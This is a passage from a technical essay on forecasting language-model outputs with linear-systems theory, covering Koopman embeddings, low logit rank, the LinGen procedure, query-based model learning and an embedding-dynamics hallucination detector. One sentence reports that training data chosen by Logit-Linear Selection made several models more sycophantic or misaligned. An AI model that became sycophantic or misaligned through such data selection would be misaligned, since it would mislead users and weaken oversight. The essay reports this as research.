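$$y(t)=-\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}A_k\,y(t-k)+g\big(u(t-\ell),\dots,u(t)\big).$$

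The output depends linearly on past outputs, while $g$ can be any function in the chosen kernel's function space. The class includes LTI systems, Hammerstein systems and Volterra series (which build the output from products of past inputs).

Let $z$ stand for the new inputs and recent outputs. The forecast is

$$\hat y=k(z)\,K^{\dagger}\,Y,$$

where $k(z)$ lists the similarities between the new situation and the recorded ones, $K$ holds the similarities among the recorded ones, $K^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, and $Y$ stacks the outputs that followed them.

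Two recorded hours are enough to forecast the squared heater. In one, a current of 1 at 0 degrees led to 1 degree. In the other, no current at 1 degree led to 0.5 degrees. The kernel measures the similarity of two hours as the product of their temperatures plus the square of the product of their currents. Each recorded hour then has similarity 1 to itself and 0 to the other. A new hour with a current of 2 at 4 degrees has similarity 4 to both, so the forecast is 4×1 + 4×0.5 = 6 degrees, which is correct. The forecast depends on the choice of kernel. If the kernel uses the product of the currents without squaring it, the same data give a similarity of 2 to the first hour and a forecast of 4 degrees.

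Hou and Raginsky prove that the forecast is exact when the features of the new situation are a weighted sum of the recorded features. Otherwise, for the simplest kind of kernel,

$$\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2=s^2\left(\lVert f_{N+1}\rVert^2-\lVert f_N\rVert^2\right).$$

Here $s$ is the distance from the new features to the nearest weighted sum of the recorded ones, and the two norms measure the complexity of the fitted law with and without the new observation. Bounding the error in advance requires a limit on the complexity of the true law, which nobody has for a black box. The popular Gaussian kernel is flexible enough to approximate any continuous function, but that flexibility also means the features of a new input are never an exact weighted sum of the recorded ones.

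The class leaves out interactions between inputs and past outputs. These interactions are common in conversation. For example, the effect of "make it shorter" depends on whether the previous response was a poem or a contract. A kernel that compares whole conversations can include them, but the method is then ordinary kernel regression and no longer uses linearity in the past outputs.

*Behavioral Systems Theory Meets Machine Learning* replaces weighted sums with a neural network that learns a two-way map between windows and points in a flat space with one dimension for each free number in a window. For an LTI system, the matrix of recorded windows provides such a map once reduced to independent columns. For a nonlinear system, the network has to learn the curved surface from data, so the approach needs no special class of nonlinearity but loses the lemma's guarantee that a finite record is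 enough.

### Koopman linear embeddings

Some nonlinear systems become exactly linear when we add the right coordinates. Consider

$$x_1(t+1)=x_1(t)+x_2(t)^2+u(t),\qquad x_2(t+1)=0.9\,x_2(t).$$

The square makes the system nonlinear. But if $x_2$ is multiplied by 0.9 at every step, its square is multiplied by 0.81, so with $z_3=x_2^2$ as a third coordinate, all three evolve linearly. Bernard Koopman introduced this way of describing nonlinear motion in 1931.

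In general, a Koopman linear embedding is a set of $n_z$ functions of the state, collected in a vector $z=\Phi(x)$, such that

$$z(t+1)=Az(t)+Bu(t),\qquad y(t)=Cz(t)+Du(t)$$

along every trajectory of the nonlinear system. Engineers usually choose the functions by hand or train a neural network to find them, and a poor choice causes errors. Shang and colleagues prove that a forecaster can skip this step. If an embedding exists, the ordinary method for recorded windows gives exact predictions without anyone knowing the functions, provided the data meet two conditions.

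The recorded windows must provide what they call *lifted excitation*. For $l$ windows of length $L$ with inputs $u^1,\dots,u^l$ and starting states $x_0^1,\dots,x_0^l$, the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix}u^1&u^2&\cdots&u^l\\ \Phi(x_0^1)&\Phi(x_0^2)&\cdots&\Phi(x_0^l)\end{bmatrix}$$

must have full row rank, which takes at least $mL+n_z$ windows. If the embedding is controllable, an input that is persistently exciting of order $L+n_z$ guarantees this. Many embeddings are not controllable. In the example above, no input can change $x_2$, so the record has to contain windows that start from different values of $x_2$.

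The initial window must also be long enough, because the embedding has trajectories that the real system lacks. For example, the linear equations allow a start with $x_2=1$ and $z_3=5$, but in the real system $z_3$ is the square of $x_2$, so it would have to be 1. Weighted sums of recorded windows can include such impossible histories. An initial window of at least $n_z$ steps from the real system excludes them, so the predicted outputs match the real ones. If the embedding is observable, meaning that enough steps of inputs and outputs determine $z$, the window needs only that many steps, a number called the observability index.

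An affine system is linear apart from a constant, and adding a coordinate that always equals 1 makes it linear. The rule that the weights sum to one is then unnecessary if the initial window is one step longer than the original system's order. For a thrown ball, three successive heights determine the acceleration due to gravity, so weights that match all three must sum to one.

Shang and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated system whose two state variables are both measured:

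$$x_1(t+1)=0.99\,x_1(t),$$
$$x_2(t+1)=0.9\,x_2(t)+x_1(t)^2+x_1(t)^3+x_1(t)^4+u(t).$$

The functions $x_1,x_2,x_1^2,x_1^3$ and $x_1^4$ form an embedding of dimension 5 with an observability index of 4. The 20-step forecast used an initial window of 4 steps, so each full window had 24 steps. The method needs $24+5=29$ such windows, which one recording of 52 steps supplies. The forecast matched the true trajectory exactly, but it drifted away when the initial window was shortened to 2 or 3 steps. The linear method treats the three powers of $x_1$ as unrelated unknowns and needs four readings of $x_2$ to determine them.

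Three competing methods did worse. The first also combined recorded windows, but it used an initial window of 2 steps and weights that sum to one, and this approach is exact only for affine systems. The other two used far more data. The second fitted a linear model to 300 preselected functions, using 200 simulated trajectories of 200 steps each. The third trained a neural network on 100,000 trajectories of 100 steps each, and its accuracy varied considerably between datasets. Shang and colleagues' method also did best in control tests, with the lowest average control cost over 100 datasets.

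The test was favourable because the system was built to have an embedding and the data contained no noise. Over the 29 windows, $x_1$ falls by only about a quarter, and over that range its first four powers are nearly linearly dependent. Exact arithmetic can separate them, but even slight measurement errors would probably obscure the differences.

### When an embedding exists

Shang and colleagues prove that if the windows of inputs and outputs have rank greater than $mL+\bar n$, the system has no embedding of dimension $\bar n$ or less. With varied currents, the squared heater's $L$-hour windows reach the full rank of $2L$, which rules out every dimension below $L$. This holds for every $L$, so the squared heater has no finite-dimensional embedding. A low rank doesn't prove that an embedding exists, since a finite record may have missed part of the behaviour. Deciding from data whether an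 embedding exists remains an open problem.

When the equations are known, there is now a precise answer. Shang, Haseli and colleagues (2026), in *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems*, show that an embedding from which one can read off the state linearly exists only if the state after any number of steps $N$ has the form

$$x(N)=\Phi_N(x(0))+B_N\begin{bmatrix}u(0)\\ \vdots\\ u(N-1)\end{bmatrix},$$

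with a matrix $B_N$ that does not depend on the starting state. The squared heater fails this condition at the first step. The system $x(t+1)=x(t)^2+u(t)$ passes at the first step but fails at the second, where the state is

$$x(0)^4+2x(0)^2u(0)+u(0)^2+u(1).$$

They prove that, under mild technical conditions, a system passes at every step only if a linear change of coordinates splits it into two parts. The first part responds linearly to the inputs and to itself. The second contains all the nonlinearity and may influence the first, but neither the inputs nor the first part affects it. In the example with $x_2^2$, the second part is $x_2$. A finite-dimensional embedding also requires that finitely many functions describe the second part linearly.

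Many familiar systems have no embedding of this kind. In a standard model of an electric motor, the input multiplies the state. In a pendulum, the torque changes the angle, and the force of gravity depends on the sine of that angle. Neither system has such an embedding, even with infinitely many functions. Adding more functions cannot make the error arbitrarily small over all states and inputs, because a limit of linear responses to the input is still linear. The paper includes an algorithm that decides from a system's equations whether such an embedding exists, but it leaves a version that works from data to future research.

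### Approximate embeddings

Real systems seldom have an exact embedding, but an approximate one can still support a guarantee. Taghieh and Park (2026), in *Stability Guarantees for Data-Driven Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems*, treat the embedding error as bounded noise in data from a linear system. They prove that a suitable controller, using only the recorded inputs and outputs, brings the system exponentially fast to a neighbourhood of its target if the error is small enough, the recorded input is persistently exciting of order $L+2n_z$, and the controller plans at least $2n_z$ steps ahead.

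Taghieh and Park work out the numbers for a model of an electrical generator with three state variables, approximated by an embedding of seven functions. The embedding's error is at most about 0.015 per step, but over 14 steps the bound on the accumulated output error reaches 1.6. The theorem then guarantees only that the state stays within about 1,000 units of its target, where normal values are around one. They call this bound "physically meaningless".

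A second theorem uses the shrinking of the error near the target to conclude that the final deviation depends only on a residual error of about $10^{-8}$. The last step of the proof seems mistaken, because it replaces the noise level over the whole region the trajectories cover with the smaller level at the target, although the bound grows with the noise. The recorded data must also cover a region wide enough to excite the system, where the error is larger. The first theorem doesn't depend on this step.

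### What the theorems would require of a language model

Whatever the readout, a Koopman linear embedding makes the output after $N$ turns equal to

$$y(N)=CA^N\Phi(x(0))+\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}CA^{N-1-k}Bu(k)+Du(N).$$

The first term depends on the conversation so far, while the others are fixed linear functions of the new messages. For a chatbot, the message "yes" would therefore have to shift the average response by the same amount after every question. But "yes" means something different after "Shall I delete the file?" than after "Shall I keep the file?" An embedding also requires the nonlinear part of the system to run independently of users' messages, and here those messages enter the same context that the network processes nonlinearly.

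A forecaster could embed each message together with everything before it, so that the embedding of "yes" reflects its meaning in context. But the inputs for later turns would then depend on responses the model has not yet produced. Predicting only the next response avoids this problem, but the task is then an ordinary regression of responses on conversations, and the lemma adds nothing to it.

If an embedding did exist, short conversations could limit prediction more than the amount of data, as they do for linear systems. An embedding of dimension 1,000 needs only as many windows as a linear system of order 1,000, and a busy service could collect those quickly. But five initial turns can reveal at most 1,920 dimensions of the embedding if each response is a vector of 384 numbers, and at most five if the readout is a single number.

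The result for approximate embeddings concerns a controller that steers a system towards a resting point and corrects it along the way. A forecaster makes no corrections, and a conversation has no resting point. A linear method could still predict well on narrow traffic, such as routine questions to a booking assistant, if the superposition test gives a result close to zero there, but that result would hold only for similar messages.

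The theory is more favourable for a single response. Once the prompt is fixed, the model generates text without further input from the user, so the condition on inputs no longer applies. At temperature zero, the process is an autonomous system, and Shang, Haseli and colleagues note that such systems always have a Koopman representation, though it may need infinitely many dimensions. With random sampling, the averages of functions of the context still evolve linearly, as they do in any Markov chain. A useful forecast needs a manageable number of such functions. Whether a few are enough has to be measured, and researchers have begun doing so with models' log-probabilities.

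## Approximate linear structure in language models' output probabilities

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) describes the closest published counterpart to the lemma for language models, an approximately low-rank table of logits. This means that a model's predictions after one text are close to a weighted sum of its predictions after other texts, much as the path of a new throw is a weighted sum of recorded paths.

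### A Hankel matrix made of text

The table uses logits with their average removed. If $c$ is the text so far and $\Sigma$ is the vocabulary, the centred logit of a token $z$ is

$$\ell(z\mid c)=\log P(z\mid c)-\frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{z'\in\Sigma}\log P(z'\mid c).$$

Removing the average does not change the model's probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

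The *extended logit matrix* has one row for each history $h$, which is a preceding text. It has one column for each combination of a future $f$, which is a continuation, and a next token $z$. Its entries are

$$\mathcal L\big(h,(f,z)\big)=\ell(z\mid h\circ f),$$

where $h\circ f$ is the history followed by the future. For the history "The cat" and an empty future, the row holds the logits of the next word. For the future "sat", it holds the logits of the word after "The cat sat". A row that covers every future up to some length thus describes completely how the model would continue the history to that length.

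Each entry depends only on the text formed by joining the history and the future, so the history "The cat" with the future "sat on" gives the same numbers as the history "The cat sat" with the future "on". An ordinary Hankel matrix has the same property with addition in place of joining, since its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $w(i+j-1)$, which depends only on $i+j$.

Computer scientists have long used such matrices to study weighted automata, which assign a number to every string. A weighted automaton starts with a vector, multiplies it by the matrix for each letter in turn, and takes a weighted sum of the final vector's entries. If a table lists these numbers with one row per beginning and one column per ending, its rank equals the number of states in the smallest automaton that computes them. With a one-letter alphabet, strings differ only in length and the table is an ordinary Hankel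 matrix. The heated room's response to a single pulse, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, gives a Hankel matrix in which each row is half the row above, so its rank is 1, the same as the room's order.

Rank plays a similar role for language models. A model has *logit rank* $d$ if its extended logit matrix has rank at most $d$ for every choice of histories and futures.

Part of the matrix has low rank by design. A language model computes its next-token logits by multiplying an internal vector, usually a few thousand numbers long, by a fixed matrix, so if the only future is the empty one, the rank can't exceed the length of that vector. Longer futures remove this limit. Even if the internal vector were a single number $c(h)$, the entries for longer futures would be multiples of $c(h\circ f)$, which could be any function of the joined text, and the rank could grow exponentially with the length of the texts.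 Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas (2026), in the Stanford slides *ReFoRM Reading Group*, also point out that a transformer's extended logit matrix need not have low rank in the worst case. Whether the matrices of trained models have low rank has to be measured.

### What the measurements found

Golowich and colleagues measured five trained models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. Four are transformers, and the fifth, Mamba, carries a running state forward instead of using attention. For the largest tables, they drew 20,000 Wikipedia texts, took histories of 50 to 200 characters from half of them, and took futures of up to 150 characters from the other half. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the full table would have had $10^{13}$ entries. For each future, they kept only the 50 tokens with the highest model probability given that future alone, which left 5 billion entries.

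Because the histories and futures came from different articles, most of the joined texts make little sense. The opening of an article about an airfield might be followed by the middle of one about a composer. Such a table tests the model on many inputs that no user would send.

In every trained model, the singular values fell roughly as a power law, $\sigma_i\approx C\,i^{-\alpha}$.

| Model | Exponent $\alpha$ |
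|---|---|
| OLMo-7b | 0.536 |
| OLMo-1b | 0.561 |
| Mamba-1.4b | 0.563 |
| Gemma-1b | 0.565 |
| Llama-1b | 0.573 |
| OLMo-1b before training | 0.374 |

For OLMo-1b, smaller tables built from other kinds of text gave exponents from 0.54 for web pages to 0.60 for scientific papers. The untrained model's lower exponent suggests the structure comes from training, and Mamba's result suggests it does not depend on attention. During OLMo-1b's training, the error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply early on and then rose slowly, a pattern nobody has explained.

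### Why one half is the threshold

The squared size of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, and the best approximation of rank $r$ keeps the $r$ largest. Under the power law, the share of the squared size that this approximation misses is

$$\frac{\sum_{i>r}i^{-2\alpha}}{\sum_{i\ge 1}i^{-2\alpha}}.$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than one half, both sums stay bounded as the number of rows grows, so some fixed rank keeps the missed share below any chosen limit. If $\alpha$ is one half or less, the sums grow without bound, and the missed share approaches one for any fixed rank. The difference matters because the complete table, which includes every possible history, is exponentially large.

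The trained models are above the threshold, but only just. The next table applies the formula to an approximation of rank 500.

| Share of squared size missed at rank 500 | 10,000 rows | 1 million rows | Unlimited rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0.536$ (OLMo-7b) | 24% | 40% | 61% |
| $\alpha=0.374$ (untrained OLMo-1b) | 58% | 88% | 100% |

With an exponent of 1, a rank-500 approximation would miss about 0.1 per cent of an unlimited table. With an exponent of 0.536, reducing the missed share to 1 per cent would take a rank of about $3\times10^{27}$, so a fixed rank is enough in theory but too large for any computer to use.

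These figures assume that the power law holds exactly. The fit leaves out the largest singular value, which probably reflects the part of the predictions that depends only on the future and not on the history, so the missed share of the whole table is smaller than these figures. But Golowich and colleagues report that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the tables grow, and the largest model they tested has the lowest exponent of the trained models. Five models are too few to establish a trend with model size, but the exponents are so little above one half that even a slight trend would matter.

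The squared size also gives equal weight to errors in the logits of likely and unlikely tokens, although an error in an unlikely token's logit hardly changes the model's behaviour. They therefore also used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero if they are identical. For example, if one distribution gives two tokens equal chances and the other gives them 78 and 22 per cent, the divergence is 0.19. In the trained models, the average divergence between the true predictions and the low-rank ones also fell roughly as a power of the rank, at about the same rate for large and small tables.

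### Relationships that carry over

Approximately low rank means that approximate linear relationships connect the histories. If these relationships held only because of the chosen futures, they would fail for a different set. Golowich and colleagues tested this in OLMo-1b by shuffling all the tokens among the futures, which turned them into nonsense. Most of the relationships still held. Trained models with different designs and training data also shared many of the relationships, far more than chance would produce. The untrained model shared few with any of the others.

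Logit-Linear Selection, a 2026 method for choosing training data, provides indirect evidence of structure shared across models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the method, which scores each pair of preferred and rejected responses by how much a system prompt raises one model's log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Training on data selected this way made several different models more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the system prompt. The differences in one model's log-probabilities thus contained information that affected the others, although the experiment did not measure rank.

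### Generating text from the logits of other texts

If a history's row is a weighted sum of other rows, the same weights should predict how the model continues that history. In a small example, the model answers only "yes" or "no", and each entry is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no".

| History | After future 1 | After future 2 | After future 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
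| Target | 1 | 4 | ? |

The first two columns give $v_A+v_B=1$ and $2v_A=4$, so $v_A=2$ and $v_B=-1$. The predicted lead after the third future is therefore $2\times1.5-1=2$, which corresponds to an 88 per cent chance of "yes". This prediction does not use the model's response to the target followed by the third future.

The full procedure, which Golowich and colleagues call LinGen, generates whole continuations.

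1. Query the model for its logits after every combination of a history and a future, and after the target followed by each future.
2. Use least squares to find the weights $v_h$ that bring the weighted sum of the histories' rows closest to the target's row.
3. Query the model for the next-token logits after each history, add them with these weights, convert the sum to probabilities with the softmax, and draw a token.
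4. Append the token to every history and return to step 3.

After the tokens $z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}$, the next token therefore comes from the distribution

$$\operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_h v_h\,\ell(\,\cdot\mid h\circ z_1\cdots z_{t-1})\Big).$$

The experiment tested the procedure on OLMo-1b, using 40,000 histories of 8 to 30 tokens and 10,000 futures, all from Wikipedia. The 50 targets came from other Wikipedia texts, and the procedure generated five 15-token continuations for each. Fitting the weights meant solving about 500,000 equations with 40,000 unknowns, so a close fit was not guaranteed, whereas it can be when a matrix has more noisy windows than equations.

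In a second test, they shuffled all the tokens among the histories, and likewise among the futures, so that the target was a weighted sum of nonsensical sequences. The table gives the KL divergence from the model's true predictions, summed over the 15 tokens.

| Method | Wikipedia histories | Shuffled histories |
|---|---|---|
| LinGen | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| LinGen with weights fitted to the empty future only | 10.79 | 14.41 |
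| OLMo-1b with only the last five tokens visible | 17.77 | 17.56 |
| Earlier version of OLMo-1b | 6.46 | 6.55 |

A total divergence of 2.85 is 0.19 per token, the same as between a 50–50 and a 78–22 prediction. The errors are noticeable, but LinGen was closer to the finished model than an earlier version of that model was after its first stage of pretraining, on 4 trillion tokens. The comparison is demanding because the earlier version already wrote fluent text. Given the start of a biography of an Indian author, LinGen continued with a literary award. With weights fitted only to the empty future, the continuation began sensibly but turned to gibberish within a few words. The shuffled histories produced rougher text, but most of it still reflected the target.

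Some features of the test made prediction easier. The targets were short, and the procedure added each generated token to every history, so the model's logits for the next step depended on the recent text. Golowich and colleagues think this is why the predictions generally improved towards the end of a continuation. The weights also had to carry less information as the text grew.

The procedure also needs logits for 400 million joined texts to fill the table, and another 40,000 queries for each new token. Anyone who can make these queries could send the target to the model instead. The experiment is therefore evidence of linear structure more than a practical way to forecast responses.

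Golowich and colleagues also prove an error bound. For a continuation of $k$ tokens, the divergence is at most

$$2k\sqrt{a\,\Delta+\gamma\,(1+\lVert v\rVert^2)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the mean squared error of the fit. The numbers $a$ and $\gamma$ describe how well the futures used for fitting cover the directions that matter in real continuations. Poor coverage and large weights both loosen the bound, just as weak excitation and large weights spoil forecasts from recorded windows. They consider the bound too loose to apply directly, but its ingredients can be estimated from samples.

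### Where the resemblance to the lemma ends

LinGen fits its weights to the model's responses to the target, much as the lemma's prediction method fits them to an initial window. But an initial window consists of events that have already happened, whereas LinGen queries the model on the target with 10,000 different endings. An ordinary log can't supply these responses because it records only one continuation of each conversation.

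This leaves the extended logit matrix of a log almost empty. To fit weights, the analyst has to compare rows under the same futures, but two different conversations rarely continue with the same text. The only future that all histories share is the empty one. Weights fitted to that future alone did far worse in the Wikipedia test, and fitting them still requires logits.

Because models share some of these relationships, Golowich and colleagues expect that an analyst could fit the weights on a different, perhaps weaker, model and then use them with the model of interest, though they did not test this. The analyst would not have to send the target to the model of interest, but would still need that model's logits after the other histories.

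A deeper difference lies in the kind of system that low rank implies. Golowich and colleagues prove that a model of texts up to length $T$ has extended logit matrices of rank at most $d$, for every length of history, if and only if it is equivalent to a system of the form

$$z_t\sim\operatorname{softmax}(B_t\,x_{t-1}),\qquad x_t=A_{z_t,t}\,x_{t-1},$$

where the state $x_t$ has $d$ numbers. They call this a time-varying *input-switched affine network*. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the version with matrices that do not change over time in 2017, as a language model whose workings would be easy to interpret. At every step, the token just drawn selects the matrix that multiplies the state.

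The proof resembles the reasoning behind the lemma. For each length of text, we choose $d$ histories whose rows span all the others. The state is the list of weights that expresses the current text's row as a weighted sum of the chosen rows. Appending a token to a chosen history gives a longer history, whose row is a weighted sum of the rows chosen for the new length, and those weights fill the matrix $A_{z,t}$. Conversely, for any fixed future, the logits are a linear function of the state, so the table has rank at most $d$.

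Such a network is linear in its state but is not an LTI system. Suppose the state is a single number, the logit of "good" minus the logit of "bad". The token "very" doubles it, and the token "not" reverses its sign. Two reviews produce states of 1 and 3. If "not" follows both, the states become −1 and −3, and their average goes from 2 to −2, just as a single state of 2 would. But if "very" follows the first review and "not" follows the second, the states become 2 and −3, and their average goes from 2 to −0.5, a change that neither token would make to a state of 2.

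Weighted sums therefore work only across histories that have the same continuation. An LTI system has no such restriction, which is why five windows of the heated room were enough to forecast any heating plan. In an input-switched network, each continuation needs its own set of recorded windows, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{75}$ possible continuations of 15 tokens. LinGen avoids this problem by appending the required tokens to every history, which is impossible with a passive log.

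If we treat each possible token as a 0-or-1 input, the network is a bilinear system, since the inputs multiply the state. The matrices also change over time, but this is a lesser obstacle because a network with fixed matrices can reproduce the same distribution if its state has $Td$ numbers instead of $d$, with a separate block for each time step. For a rank of 500 and texts of 1,000 tokens, the state would have 500,000 numbers.

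### Learning the model from samples or from queries

A model can have low rank and still be hard to learn from its outputs. Suppose a model writes 100 random bits, then a final bit that shows whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones, with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The model's predictions depend only on the parity of the secret bits so far, so the table has at most two distinct rows for each length of history, and the model's state is only two numbers.

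Finding the secret subset from sampled texts is the *noisy parity* problem. Cryptographers assume that no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the number of bits. Golowich and colleagues conclude that, under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every input-switched affine network from samples.

The same model is easy to learn with queries. The analyst asks for the probabilities of the last bit after 100 zeros, then asks again with one zero changed to a one. If the probabilities swap, the changed bit belongs to the secret subset. Testing every position this way takes 101 queries in total.

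For this model, a log that includes log-probabilities would also be enough. An analyst could use them to determine the true parity behind each noisy last bit, then find the subset by Gaussian elimination from slightly more than 100 varied texts. The general guarantee, however, assumes the analyst can choose the queries.

That guarantee covers every model whose exact logit rank is at most $d$. An algorithm can learn a close copy of such a model with query count and running time polynomial in the rank, vocabulary size, text length and required accuracy. For each text length, it keeps a list of histories and a list of futures. It samples texts from the model and looks for a history and a future that raise the rank of the table when added to the lists. Since the rank cannot exceed $d$, this can happen only a limited number of times for each length. Van Waarde's method for choosing inputs to a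 linear system similarly raises the rank of the data by one at each step.

The hardness result describes the worst case. Language models learn from samples of text, so evidently not all ordinary language is as hard to learn as noisy parity. But they learn from trillions of tokens, far more than a customer's log contains. The result rules out a general guarantee for logs of text alone, even for models of very low rank.

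### Approximate rank

Real models do not have exactly low rank, so the query guarantee does not apply to them directly. A follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), extends the guarantee to models whose logits are close to a low-rank table on average. The average is over histories and futures drawn independently from the model's own distribution, apart from a few tokens drawn uniformly at random, so the error may be large on rare texts.

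Approximate rank makes learning harder, partly because samples may not show differences that matter once the logits are combined. Suppose one token leads another by 40 logits after history A and by 20 after history B. Even after B, the trailing token has a chance of only about two in a billion, so a log of ordinary responses would look the same for both histories. If a weighted sum multiplies both rows of logits by 1/40, however, the leads become 1 and 0.5, and the leading token's probabilities become 73 and 62 per cent. The algorithm therefore starts with a small set of futures, tests its predictions against the model, and adds any future it finds that the current weights predict badly.

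The weights can also grow exponentially as the text gets longer, and the errors grow with them. The algorithm prevents this by recomputing the weights for all earlier steps together at each new token, with a limit of 2 on the size of every weight.

Golowich and colleagues prove that this method runs in polynomial time and produces a distribution close to the model's, provided the approximation error is small enough. They then measured the error for OLMo2-1b, using 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens that the model had generated. This is a more natural test than joining excerpts from different Wikipedia texts, although each future still came from a different text than the history before it. The average error was roughly proportional to $d^{-0.1}$, where $d$ is the rank, and hardly changed when they used only half or a quarter of the entries.

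An exponent of −0.1 means that halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. The theorem requires the error to fall as a large power of the rank, because its bound also grows with the rank, so it doesn't yet guarantee that anyone can learn OLMo2-1b accurately. In a demonstration, a simplified version of the algorithm produced a rank-4,000 copy of TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The copy's stories were readable but odd. In one of them, a baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper".

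### Larger models

OLMo-7b appears to be the largest model with a published measurement of logit rank, and commercial models are much larger. The published measurements also use short excerpts, while a deployed model may receive a long system prompt, several documents and many turns of conversation. The network that Golowich and colleagues construct to repeat $n$ random bits needs a state of $n+1$ numbers, so a model that can quote any part of a long document may need a high rank. In April 2026, Mehrotra and colleagues still listed as an open question whether weights fitted on open models would work on the most capable commercial ones.

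Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, study a different regularity, which holds within a single context. They found that in models with up to 3 billion parameters, the $r$-th largest logit is approximately $\mu-\alpha\log r$. Sorted random numbers from a normal distribution follow the same kind of curve almost as well, so we can learn little about language from the shape alone. The slope is more informative, because training raises it from about 0.2 to between 1.4 and 1.7.

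Their formula could help when an endpoint returns only the most likely tokens. It reconstructed the sorted probabilities of the whole vocabulary from the 500 largest logits with little error. But it recovers the sizes of the missing logits, not the tokens they belong to, so it cannot fill the gaps in an extended logit matrix.

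## Linear models fitted to embedded responses and conversations

Logs often contain text but rarely contain logits. An embedding model can turn each token of a logged response into a vector, which makes the response a trajectory. An analyst can then fit linear dynamics to these trajectories without access to the model that generated the responses. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* uses this idea to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements.

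### Two matrices and one score

The detector needs a set of responses that people have already labelled as correct or hallucinated.

1. Run each response through an open embedding model and keep the vector for every token. The five models tested have between 30 million and 8 billion parameters.
2. Project the vectors onto the 500 directions in which the fitting data vary most. Call the result $y_k$ for token $k$.
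3. Add products of the strongest coordinates, up to fourth order, to get a longer vector $z_k$. The hope is that these extra coordinates approximate a Koopman linear embedding.
4. Put the vectors from all correct responses side by side in a matrix $X$ and their successors in $X^+$. The least-squares fit is $A_c=X^+X^\dagger$, where $X^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse. Fit $A_h$ to the hallucinated responses in the same way.
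5. For a new response, use each matrix to predict every token's vector from the one before. Call the sizes of the errors $\epsilon_{c,k}$ and $\epsilon_{h,k}$, and compute

$$\Delta\mathcal E=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k\epsilon_{h,k}^2}-\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k\epsilon_{c,k}^2}.$$

A score below a chosen threshold means "hallucinated".

This is close to the lemma's prediction method with a one-step initial window and no inputs. The vector $X^\dagger z$ gives each recorded token a weight, and the forecast $A_cz=X^+(X^\dagger z)$ applies the same weights to the tokens that followed them.

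Suppose each token gives a single number, which is multiplied by 0.5 at every step in correct responses and by −0.5 in hallucinated ones. A new response gives the numbers 4, 2.2 and 0.9. The model for correct responses predicts 2 and then 1.1, with errors of 0.2 each. The model for hallucinated responses predicts −2 and then −1.1, with errors of 4.2 and 2. The score is about 4.4, so the response is classified as correct.

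### Accuracy and cost

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Guessing scores 50 per cent on this measure. The ranges cover the five embedding models.

| Dataset | Entries for fitting | Entries for testing | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (summaries) | 2,000 | 8,000 | 80.1–99.3% |
| FELM (maths, science and other subjects) | 746 | 100 | 63.5–68.4% |
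| WikiBio (biographies) | 206 | 32 | 65.2–69.3% |

An early version of GPT-4, used as a judge, reached 67.1 per cent on FELM. On WikiBio, Wilson and Akrout compared the detector with SelfCheckGPT, which samples more responses to the same prompt and looks for disagreement. The detector was slightly better at finding false sentences and slightly worse at finding true ones. It also takes less computation, because it needs only one pass through an embedding model and two matrix multiplications per token, with no further calls to the model under study.

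The comparison favours the detector in two ways. The detector learned from labelled examples and its competitors did not, so its advantage may come from the labels rather than the dynamics. Wilson and Akrout also report accuracy at the threshold that maximises it, which matters most for the small test sets.

The detector's 99.3 per cent accuracy on HaluEval may partly come from separating two styles of writing, because HaluEval pairs existing reference summaries with false ones written by ChatGPT. Accuracy is far lower on WikiBio, where a language model wrote both the true and the false sentences. The HaluEval result also comes from a version of Llama-3 modified so that each token's vector reflects later tokens as well as earlier ones. The vector for token $k$ therefore already contains information about token $k+1$, so predicting the next vector from it is not a forecast.

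The fitted matrices depend on the embedding model used to fit them. When Wilson and Akrout fitted them with one embedding model and tested them with another, balanced accuracy on HaluEval averaged 54 per cent.

### Why the error could fall exponentially

The same two researchers supplied a theory in a second paper. Akrout and Wilson (2026), in *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, assume that every response follows one of two linear systems,

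$$z_{k+1}=A_cz_k+\xi_k\qquad\text{or}\qquad z_{k+1}=A_hz_k+\xi_k.$$

Both systems are stable, meaning that the influence of the past decays over time. The noise $\xi_k$ is Gaussian and independent from step to step, and its mean and covariance may differ between the two systems.

The example with multipliers of 0.5 and −0.5 shows why the order of the tokens matters. With noise of variance 1, the individual values have the same distribution in both systems, with mean 0 and variance $1/(1-0.25)=4/3$. A classifier that ignores order can only guess. But neighbouring values usually have the same sign in the first system and opposite signs in the second. At each step, the two squared errors differ by

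$$(y_{k+1}+0.5y_k)^2-(y_{k+1}-0.5y_k)^2=2y_ky_{k+1},$$

so with a threshold of zero the detector simply checks whether the products of neighbours add up to a positive number.

With two tokens, it is wrong a third of the time. Each further token adds evidence, and the expected total grows in proportion to the length $L$ while its random variation grows only as $\sqrt L$, so the total becomes exponentially unlikely to have the wrong sign. In this example, a standard bound on the error rate is $0.433\times0.894^{L-2}$, which is 0.2 per cent for 50 tokens and less than one in 100,000 for 100 tokens.

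Akrout and Wilson prove a bound of this type for vectors. The printed version has roughly the square of the length in the exponent, which seems to be a mistake, because no test can separate two such systems that fast. A rate exponential in the length is still correct if the assumptions hold.

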